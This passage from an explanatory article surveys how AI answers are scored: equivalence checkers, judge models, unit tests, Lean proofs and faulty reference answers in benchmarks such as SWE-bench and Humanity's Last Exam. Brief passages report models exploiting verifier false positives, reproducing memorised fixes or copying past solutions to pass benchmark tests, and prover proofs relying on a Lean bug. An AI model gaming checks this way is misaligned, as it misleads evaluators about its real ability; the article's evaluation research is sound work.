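Checking the key has to come first. If the key has 7 where the right answer is 6, a better comparison will only accept more ways of writing 7. Wrong references are common enough for this to matter, and according to Gupta and Joshi, verifying them again was the only remedy that worked. The study they cite, by Zhu and Kang (2026), also shows how hard it is to be sure that an answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang built a deliberately faulty key from model answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of these were right, because the original key was incomplete or the comparison had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

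An equivalence checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it and the reference into mathematical objects, and tests whether the two are equal. It can therefore match "1/2" with "0.5" and "12/36" with "1/3". The checker can still fail at each step, by looking for the answer in the wrong place, failing to parse the notation, or using an unsuitable test of equality.

Xin (2026), whose audit Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested four configurations of widely used checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference. The most successful configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the least successful 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on forms that it was supposed to handle. Changing a few settings can therefore recover a large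 share of the rejected answers.

The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. That tolerance is sensible for a measured quantity but wrong for a count, such as the number of ways to seat a group of people.

### How often matching rules reject right answers

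Gupta and Joshi take their main figures on false negatives from two papers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in a study of verifiers for mathematics, found that matching rules accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers (their recall). Precision on mathematics was at least 99%, so the answers the rules accepted were almost always right. On general science questions, where answers are more often phrases, recall was only 35% to 58%.

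Low recall can distort a benchmark. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score between 69% and 74% under the mathematical rules, and between 28% and 46% under the scientific ones. A model that writes its answers in the expected form could therefore outscore a more accurate one that doesn't.

The other figure comes from the paper that introduced TinyV, a small language model for rechecking rejected answers (Xu and colleagues, 2025). Of 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected, 38.5% were correct. The rule had rejected these mostly because they differed from the reference in language, format or notation. The 38.5% is a share of the rule's rejections, and the share of right answers it rejects can be much lower. Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and the rule has a recall of 0.86. It rejects 112 right answers along with the 200 wrong ones, so 36% of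 its rejections are mistakes, although it rejects only 14% of the right answers.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, provide a rough cross-check. While training a small Qwen model on mathematics, they sent some of the rule's rejections to TinyV, which overturned 22.9% of them. The share evidently varies with the model, the questions and the rule. It also depends on how reliable TinyV is, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported its false-positive rate.

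### The price of a looser comparison

Replacing a rule with a judge model should recover right answers in unfamiliar notation, but the judge can also accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite Cai and colleagues for a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so in this test it was worse than the rule even at recognising right answers, which it was meant to improve.

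If half of a model's answers are right, about 29% of those this judge accepts will be wrong, and if only a fifth are right, about 62% will be wrong. The rule would accept no wrong answers in either case.

Other judges make the opposite mistake and reject right answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Verifiers trained specifically to compare answers are usually more accurate than general-purpose language models, though they still reject some valid variants of the reference answer.

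A common compromise is to keep the rule and use a model to check only the answers the rule rejects. This preserves the rule's reliable acceptances and limits the model's mistakes to those rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that using TinyV this way during training raised benchmark scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. A similar combination by Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

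Cai and colleagues had less success. They compared several rewards on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. "Appeals" means that TinyV rechecked a sample of the rule's rejections.

| Starting model | Before training | Rule | Judge model | Rule with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
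| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The judge model gave worse rewards than the rule for all four models, and it left Llama below its starting point. Appeals alone beat the rule for only one model, by 0.4 points. This may be partly because Cai and colleagues rechecked only about a tenth of the rejections. On the smallest Qwen model, 8.1% of responses went to appeal and TinyV overturned 22.9% of those, so fewer than 2% of rewards changed. That could explain why appeals gained so little, but not why three of the models did worse.

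The last column uses the appeals differently, to estimate how often the rule rejects right answers and then adjust the training for it. If the rule rejects 20% of right answers, the method gives each rejected answer a weight of −0.8 and each accepted answer a weight of +0.2. Right answers then get an average weight of

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

while wrong answers, if the rule rejects them all, always get −0.8. On average, training pushes down only the wrong answers, and the probability they lose goes to the right ones. This beat the uncorrected rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points. It is the method that Cai and colleagues proposed, so an independent test would be useful, but it suggests that developers can sometimes compensate for a rule's errors without replacing the rule.

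### Why a more accurate verifier can add little in training

xVerify is a language model trained to decide whether an answer matches a reference. It is far more accurate at this than Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. Yet when its developers used it as the reward in training, the resulting model did only 0.8 points better than one trained with Math-Verify, according to Gupta and Joshi.

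A simple model of training explains part of this. Let ρ⁻ be the share of right answers that a verifier rejects, and ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one an average of ρ⁺. Since training compares answers to the same question, what matters is the difference between these averages:

J = 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺

If the errors are random, J scales the training signal without changing its direction. For the rule on MATH-500, J is 1 − 0.104 − 0, or about 0.90. A perfect verifier would raise J to 1 and strengthen the signal by about 12%. The model should then learn somewhat faster, but with enough training it may perform nearly the same under either verifier. For the judge model, J is only 0.50.

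Two verifiers with the same J may still have different effects. In an experiment on code that Gupta and Joshi cite, J was 0.3 in both conditions, but the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with no errors. A verifier that avoids many false negatives but adds a few false positives may therefore help the model less than its accuracy suggests, especially if the policy learns to exploit the false positives.

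The policy can also adapt to a strict rule. During training with Math-Verify, models learned to put their answers in the box that the checker looks for, so many of the false negatives that xVerify would have prevented may have stopped occurring. A verifier's measured accuracy doesn't reflect this adaptation, because developers measure it on a fixed collection of answers, often from many models that format their answers differently.

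Some false negatives persist, though, because the rule's mistakes cluster. If the reference has an unusual form, the rule may reject every right answer to that question. All the answers then earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. Xin found signs of this in groups of eight answers, where errors in the same group had a correlation of 0.53, although some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

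Better comparison probably has more to offer outside mathematics. In general science, replacing a verifier that has few false positives and a recall of 0.35 to 0.58 with a perfect one would make the signal 1.7 to 2.9 times as strong. But matching phrases requires judging their meaning, which developers usually leave to a language model, and that brings back false positives.

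## The case for checking the answer itself

Even a perfect comparison only shows that an output agrees with a reference answer someone wrote. People who hold the third view prefer to test whether the output does its job, by running the program, checking the proof or reading the translation beside the original. A sound check doesn't penalise a right answer for unusual wording or reward a wrong one for looking right.

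### Running the program

The view is most convincing for code, because two programs can look different and behave identically. Suppose a function has to return the larger of two numbers, and the reference is `return max(a, b)`. The wrong program `return min(a, b)` differs from the reference in only one of seven tokens, while the correct program `return a if a > b else b` shares only three of its eight tokens with it.

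Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, looked for this effect in the output of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. At the time, most researchers scored generated code by exact match or BLEU against a reference program. They computed BLEU scores for many attempts at each problem and, for four random problems, plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately. The two distributions overlapped considerably, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a BLEU score whether a particular program works. Right programs may still score higher on average, which is enough for Papineni and colleagues' argument about averaging, but there is little reason to rely on an average when a computer can run the program.

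They instead scored Codex with unit tests, which call a function with chosen inputs and check the outputs. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. They wrote the problems by hand because the public code in the model's training data already contained solutions to many existing problems.

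The usual score on such a benchmark is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. Drawing just k programs per problem would give a noisy estimate, so the evaluator draws a larger number n, counts the c programs that pass, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs are failures. For example, suppose a model writes five programs and two of them pass. There are ten ways to choose two programs, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 2/5)², gives 0.64, and on average it comes out too low. The benchmark score is the mean over all problems.

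Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Benefiting from the extra attempts requires knowing which of the hundred programs works, and a user who wants a new function usually has no tests for it. When one of a hundred programs from a further-trained version of Codex was chosen by the probability the model gave it, the program passed 44.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% when it was chosen using the tests.

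Hidden tests are now the normal way to score code, and similarity has a smaller role. For example, *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a multilingual code generation system, uses pass@1 as its main measure. It uses CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares program structure, only to check whether training is stable. This is reasonable because a graded score can still change early in training, when nearly every program fails its tests.

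### Checks for other kinds of answer

A database query is also a program, so an evaluator can run it and compare the rows it returns with the expected rows. This gives full credit to a query that does the same thing as the reference in a different way. But a match shows only that the two queries return the same rows on one database. If the question is who earns more than 50,000, a query for people who earn 50,000 or more returns the same rows unless somebody earns exactly that amount. The expected rows usually come from a reference query, whose author may have misread the question. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of the items in one sample of such data.

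A checked formal proof offers a much stronger guarantee than a test suite because it covers every case of a theorem rather than a sample of inputs. In the language Lean, people write mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel doesn't need a reference proof, and it checks a proof nobody has thought of before in the same way as a familiar one.

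For translation, the nearest equivalent is quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is from the source text and the translation alone. The source is a sensible basis for judgement because it determines what the translation has to convey, and a careless reference can't distort the score because none is used. But a translation can't be run like a program, so the score has to come from a learned metric or a judge model, which may misinterpret either text. Lavie's WMT25 results suggest that quality estimation works well for ranking systems but is less reliable for scoring single translations, where references still help.

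Grammar correction works in the same way, with the faulty sentence as the source. The standard metric, ERRANT, compares a system's edits with those in a reference correction, so it penalises a fluent rewrite even if every error is gone. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, trained a reward model called SURE that takes only the faulty sentence and the correction as input. On SEEDA, a collection of human judgements of twelve correction systems, ERRANT's scores for the systems correlated with the human ones at 0.242, and SURE's at 0.927. When two sets of fluent human rewrites were added, ERRANT's correlation fell to −0.656 and SURE's rose to 0.970.

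Two unusual entries among fourteen can change a correlation a lot, and ERRANT's rank correlation fell less, from 0.084 to −0.305. The use of references may also not be the cause. JELV 2.0, another metric in the same comparison, uses references too, and its correlation rose from 0.883 to 0.938. ERRANT's low correlation seems to come largely from matching edits one by one.

A reward model also depends on whose judgements it learns from. SURE learned from pairs of corrections on which three language models agreed, so it may share their preferences. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, trained a reward model on SEEDA's human judgements. On held-out SEEDA judgements, its choice matched the human preference 84% of the time, against 47% for ERRANT and 83% for GPT-5. They warn that their model may have inherited the annotators' biases and may not suit other kinds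 of learner or text.

The remaining option is to have an expert read the answer. OpenAI points to its benchmark GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. An expert can recognise a good solution that nobody anticipated, but has to read every new output, so the work grows with each system and version tested.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

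A test suite checks a program on only some of its possible inputs. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, ten randomly chosen tests will all miss the fault about 90% of the time, while 764 tests will all miss it about one time in 2,000. Real tests are not random, and a good programmer aims them at the cases most likely to fail, but small suites still miss many faults.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much HumanEval's tests missed. They had ChatGPT write difficult inputs for each problem and used a program to produce many variations on them, which raised the average number of tests per problem to 764. When they rescored 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the new ones.

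One of the newly caught programs had to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. On HumanEval's short test lists, the output happened to be in the right order, so the program passed.

Liu and colleagues got the expected outputs for the new tests by running HumanEval's reference programs on the new inputs. Their method therefore still relies on a reference answer, although it compares the programs' outputs rather than their text. This removes the problem of paraphrase, but the reference can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report faults in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

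Adding tests can therefore create false negatives while removing false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study by Zhang of MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The original tests had accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these disputed programs were wrong. Gupta and Joshi also cite a 2026 audit by Rajan, in which tests that a language model had written to repair weak test suites were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected even the reference solution.

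People also write bad tests. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives an example from MBPP, where a function has to decide whether every container in a list is empty. In one test, the expected answer is "true" for a list whose first container holds 1 and 2, so a correct program fails.

### Tests that reject right programs

SWE-bench takes its problems from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and the description of a reported fault, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Those tests come from the project programmers' own fix, so whoever wrote them had one particular solution in mind. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to a problem, and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

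The review missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution that uses another name fails whether or not it works. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three.

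The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that models often failed, so it overstates the benchmark's overall fault rate. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Because the engineers looked only at failures, they were also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. Such tests would mostly affect problems that models appeared to solve.

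Some models could pass the unfair tests by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the project's release notes. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Tests like these may reject a model's own solution even when it is as good as the reference, while a model that remembers the reference passes. People make the same complaint about scoring answers by comparing their text with a reference.

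OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate panel, with five engineers reviewing each flagged task, counted 249 (34.1%). This time the audit also found lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers put these at 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents at 4.1%. Even experts with plenty of time and the reference solution can disagree about whether a test is fair.

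The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails only 19.7% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests and lucky guesses could explain some of those passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

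These audits are stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against running code to check answers. Most of the faults came from reusing tests written for another purpose, and OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. But those developers could also write faulty tests, and the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified in 2024 missed the very kinds of faults they were looking for.

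### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement correctly translates the original problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mistranslations in five widely used sets of Lean problems.

Some mistranslations make a problem impossible. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement (a − b) + b = a is true in ordinary arithmetic, but with this subtraction it is false when a is 2 and b is 3, so nobody can prove it. Other mistranslations make a problem too easy. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but the formal version leaves out the equality cases. In another benchmark, an early version of one problem had assumptions that contradicted each other. Anything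 follows from a contradiction, so a prover could finish without doing any of the mathematics.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked demonstration that something was wrong. The versions overlap, so these totals count some faults more than once, and many of the other warnings are probably harmless. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 demonstrated faults in 5,560 problems. That rate looks much lower than SWE-bench's, but the checkers find only mechanical faults, such as truncated subtraction, and can't detect when a well-formed statement differs in meaning from the original problem.

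Language models can read for meaning, but they raise so many false alarms that a person has to make the final decision. On 92 problems that included known mistakes, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real. Checking the statement is well worth the effort because, once it is right, the kernel can check any number of proofs of it, however different they are.

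Mistranslations can distort scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 20 problems with demonstrated faults. Two provers had scored zero on them because the statements were unprovable, but after correction one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where many of the faulty statements were weaker than the originals, repairing them lowered the provers' scores. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, their effects may partly cancel out, so the total score can look reasonable even when many individual results are wrong.

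Aristotle, a system by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list of open questions. The proof was valid, but the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

The checking software can fail as well. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and a stricter tool now checks which axioms and tactics a proof uses. A wrong statement is harder to deal with, because the software is working as it should.

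### Questions with nothing to run

Many tasks have no direct check of this kind. If someone asks whether to change jobs, the result of the advice appears months later, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A reader can use documents to check the dates in an account of why a war began, but historians who have read the same documents still disagree about the causes. A reader can also check whether each claim in a summary is in the source document, but deciding which claims to include is a matter of judgement.

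One proposal for summaries is to score them against the source document. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, give each n-gram in the document a weight, which is high if the n-gram is common in that document and rare in others. The score is

score = (α / N) × (sum of the weights of the n-grams in the summary)

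where N is the sum of all the weights in the document and α is a penalty for length, without which a copy of the whole document would get the highest score. The table shows how well the score and some alternatives matched people's ranking of summarisation systems by relevance, that is, by whether the summaries contained the main ideas.

| Method | Uses a reference | News | Scientific papers | Government reports |
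|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | yes | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Weighted overlap with the source | no | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Judge model | no | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Judge model and ROUGE-1 | yes | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

For news, both methods without a reference did better than ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. For long documents, ROUGE-1 did better, perhaps because it is easier to compare a summary with a short human summary than with a long report. The figures for long documents are imprecise because they come from 12 systems and only 18 documents of each kind, but they give little support for abandoning references.

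Weighted overlap also doesn't check whether a summary is true. It measures similarity to the source instead of similarity to a reference, so a summary of the drug trial that drops the "not" would still share most of its n-grams with the report. Gigant and colleagues also admit that a system could get a high score by stringing together the document's highest-weighted phrases, and they rely on separate measures of fluency to catch that.

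For advice and other open questions, the main proposal is a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular question. A rubric for a question about chest pain might include whether the reply tells the user when to call an ambulance. A judge model then marks which criteria the reply meets. Each of these judgments is narrower than an overall grade, and a person can inspect the list and dispute its criteria.

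The judge still makes mistakes. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, and wrongly rejected 6.8% and 4.4% of met criteria. The verdicts of a panel of stronger models were treated as correct, so these figures measure agreement between models. A rubric may also leave out something important, and then even a perfect judge gives the wrong grade. In another study they cite, a model trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them.

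## How often reference answers are wrong and what that does to scores

Comparing outputs with references makes sense only if the references are mostly right. It was easy to assume they were when professional translators or subject experts wrote them and the systems being tested were plainly worse. Since 2025, audits have found serious faults in the references of several well-known tests. The harm from a wrong reference depends largely on whether any system repeats its mistake.

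### Marking human translations for errors

In some WMT evaluations, annotators check the human reference for errors in the same way as the machine translations. They use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a minor error usually adds 1 point and a major error 5, so a lower total is better. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects these annotations for 2022 to 2024.

In 2022 and 2023, the reference came first in five of the six language pairs, but in 2024 it came first in none of the three. It was second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. The best system led the reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 points per segment (a sentence or short passage), less than half the penalty for a minor error. Human references still came first in five language pairs at WMT25.

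The share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 18.6% for English to Spanish in 2024 to 86.7% for Chinese to English in 2023. These figures don't show how many references have errors that matter. Annotators vary in strictness, and the two language pairs with the highest shares also had the most errors marked in their machine translations. Many of the errors are also trivial. Of several thousand style errors in the English to German references of 2022, annotators rated only one as major. Additions that the source doesn't support were much rarer, at about 22 per thousand segments, but about half were major.

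### What damaged references do to metrics

To find out how bad references affect scores, Kim and colleagues damaged good ones on purpose. They started from translations of 705 English segments into German, Chinese and Korean, which people had already edited, and made seven damaged versions of the references:

- typing errors, such as "I ahve a book"
- fragments of the source left untranslated
- a translation into the wrong language
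- a neighbouring sentence in place of the right one
- a neighbouring sentence added to the right one
- a reversed meaning, with a "not" added or removed
- swapped names, such as Pablo Picasso for Vicente Siso

Each metric then scored the same output twice, against the clean reference and against the damaged one. The violation rate is the share of segments in which the output scored higher against the damaged reference. Kim and colleagues also report the average drop in score.

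They tested eight metrics. Five use references: chrF, BERTScore and the learned metrics UniTE, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL. The other three are reference-free versions or relatives of the learned metrics, and they serve as a baseline because their scores can't change when the reference does. The table gives the results for chrF and MetricX-24, averaged over the three languages. The two metrics have different scales, so their falls can't be compared.

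| Damage to the reference | chrF: violation rate | chrF: average fall | MetricX-24: violation rate | MetricX-24: average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.00 | 19.7 | 0.01 | 8.10 |
| Untranslated fragments | 0.01 | 25.5 | 0.01 | 9.56 |
| Wrong language | 0.00 | 40.0 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Neighbouring sentence instead | 0.00 | 26.9 | 0.04 | 7.11 |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0.00 | 13.0 | 0.00 | 7.23 |
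| Reversed meaning | 0.06 | 5.3 | 0.04 | 1.16 |
| Swapped names | 0.98 | −43.3 | 0.23 | 1.18 |

Kim and colleagues treat a fall in score as a good sign, since it means the metric distinguishes the damaged reference from the clean one. But the translation being scored is the same in both cases, so anyone comparing systems this way would be marking it down for errors in the reference.

The drops in score don't match how serious the errors in the reference are. A translation lost 19.7 points of chrF when the reference had typing errors, which any reader could ignore, but only 5.3 when the reference stated the opposite of the source. MetricX-24 shows the same pattern. A reversed reference therefore lowers a correct translation's score only slightly, but it also gives a small advantage to a wrong translation that matches it.

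MetricX-24's scores barely changed when references were in the wrong language, probably because its underlying model was built to handle many languages. This does little harm to a correct output's score, since a reference that translates the same sentence into Korean still has the right meaning.

An evaluator can use a reference-free metric to find some of the bad references. Kim and colleagues measured how much each learned metric's score differed from that of its reference-free counterpart. A large difference identified untranslated fragments and misplaced sentences with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

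### The swapped names

Kim and colleagues' main finding, shown in the last row of the table, is that no family of metrics detects a wrong name in the reference, and that overlap metrics even reward it. The violation rate was 0.98 for chrF, 0.95 for BERTScore, 0.65 for UniTE, 0.27 for xCOMET and 0.23 for MetricX-24.

Swapping a name in the reference seems unlikely to raise chrF by 43 points. If the output and the clean reference both mention Vicente Siso, changing the reference to Pablo Picasso means the two texts share fewer characters, so the score should fall slightly. It could rise only if the output already had the wrong name, and then not by much.

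The most likely explanation is that the swapped references differ from the clean ones in more than their names. In Kim and colleagues' German example, the source sentence is about how long a device runs on a full charge and names nobody. The clean reference begins "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist", but the swapped one, "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", starts with a surname and is worded differently.

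The scores also support this. References in the wrong language lowered chrF by 40 points on average, and chrF can't go below zero, so the outputs must have averaged at least 40 against the clean references. The swapped references raised the score by 43 points, which puts it at 83 or more if segments with names are typical of the rest. Independent translations of the same text rarely agree that closely. Elsewhere in the paper, one human translation scores between 52 and 60 against another. One would expect a score as high as 83 if the swapped reference were a copy of the output with a name changed.

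The rise was also largest (49.3 points) in the segments with the fewest swapped names and smallest (32.5 points) in those with the most. Again, this is what we would expect if each swap moved a near-copy of the output further from it. Kim and colleagues may have swapped names in a machine translation instead of in the clean reference, although they don't describe doing so. In their human check, annotators preferred the clean reference to the damaged one in 99.8% of pairs, but they would have done so even if the rest of the wording had also changed, so the check wouldn't have revealed this.

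Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems, which form 36 pairs, against clean references and references with swapped names. With swapped names, up to 8 pairs changed order under chrF and up to 3 under MetricX-24. The names may not have caused these changes, because if the swapped references came from one system's output, that system would move up regardless of the names.

It is also puzzling that chrF kept all nine systems in their original order when the references for German were in Chinese or Korean. German text has little in common with either language except digits, punctuation and the occasional name in Latin letters, so one would expect at least a few changes.

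In a separate test, Kim and colleagues looked at naturally occurring errors in references. They scored one of WMT24's two English-to-German human references against the other, on 288 segments where annotators had found no error in the one being scored. Its chrF score averaged 59.9 where the other reference was also free of errors, and 52.2 where it wasn't. But CometKiwi, which doesn't use the reference, also gave lower scores in the second group, so those segments may be harder. The paper also reports that chrF's correlation with human scores turned negative in that group, but this is difficult to interpret because translations without marked errors should all have the same human score.

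The paper is therefore good evidence that references contain errors and that several kinds of damage to references lower the scores of unchanged outputs. The experiment behind its figures for names needs to be repeated with only the names changed. Name errors do occur in real references, and made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of the reference errors in the three WMT releases with separate counts for them.

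### Summaries that go beyond their source

Summarisation had this problem earlier. Gigant and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues of XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In 76.9% of the human-written summaries, the article didn't support at least one word. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as its summary, and journalists often put details there that they don't repeat later in the article.

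A detail in the reference may well be true even if it is missing from the text the system is given. For example, the reference may be an article's opening sentence, which gives a minister's full name, while the system is given only the rest of the article, which uses just the surname. A summary that sticks to the given text then loses marks for leaving out the first name, and one that fills in a plausible first name sometimes gains marks.

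Gigant and colleagues also tested much worse references. They took a growing share of the reference summaries of scientific papers and replaced each with three random sentences from the paper it summarised. As the share grew, ROUGE-1's ranking of systems agreed less with people's. Combining ROUGE-1 with their own score, which compares a summary with the source, made the ranking more robust.

### Wrong keys in hard question sets

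A wrong answer key does more damage than a clumsy translation, because an answer compared with the key usually gets full marks or none. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium present Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. Its makers wanted a harder test because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. MMLU also had faults, and Gema and colleagues had already published a rechecked version of part of it, called MMLU-Redux.

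In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used a literature-searching agent and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

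According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, one reason for the errors is that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The makers probably made this worse by seeking questions that the best models of the time would fail.

Suppose a benchmark keeps only the questions that models get wrong. People submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers. If the models can solve 90% of the other 950, only 95 of those are kept. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions are kept too, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the final set then has wrong reference answers, compared with 5% of the submissions.

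A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. Experts checked each question, answer and worked solution separately, and several language models tried each question eight times. The audit found 668 items sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Far fewer than 1,143 items had a wrong reference answer, because many needed repairs only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score.

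One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts each one with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the token. The question asks for the acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The old key had "less than 1", on the grounds that rounding differs slightly between the two computations. In theory the ratio is 1, and the new key has exactly 1. A model that gave the textbook answer had been losing the mark.

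The table gives the percentage of text-only questions that each of six models answered correctly before and after the repairs. "Repaired" covers only questions where the question or the final answer changed.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Repaired, before | Repaired, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
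| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the repaired questions and 9.95 points overall. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the repaired questions made up about a quarter of the total (9.95/38.0). That share is probably a better estimate of how many questions had a fault that could affect the score.

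The gains may be somewhat overstated. Language models helped find faults and suggest repairs, so the new answer keys may favour answers that such models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

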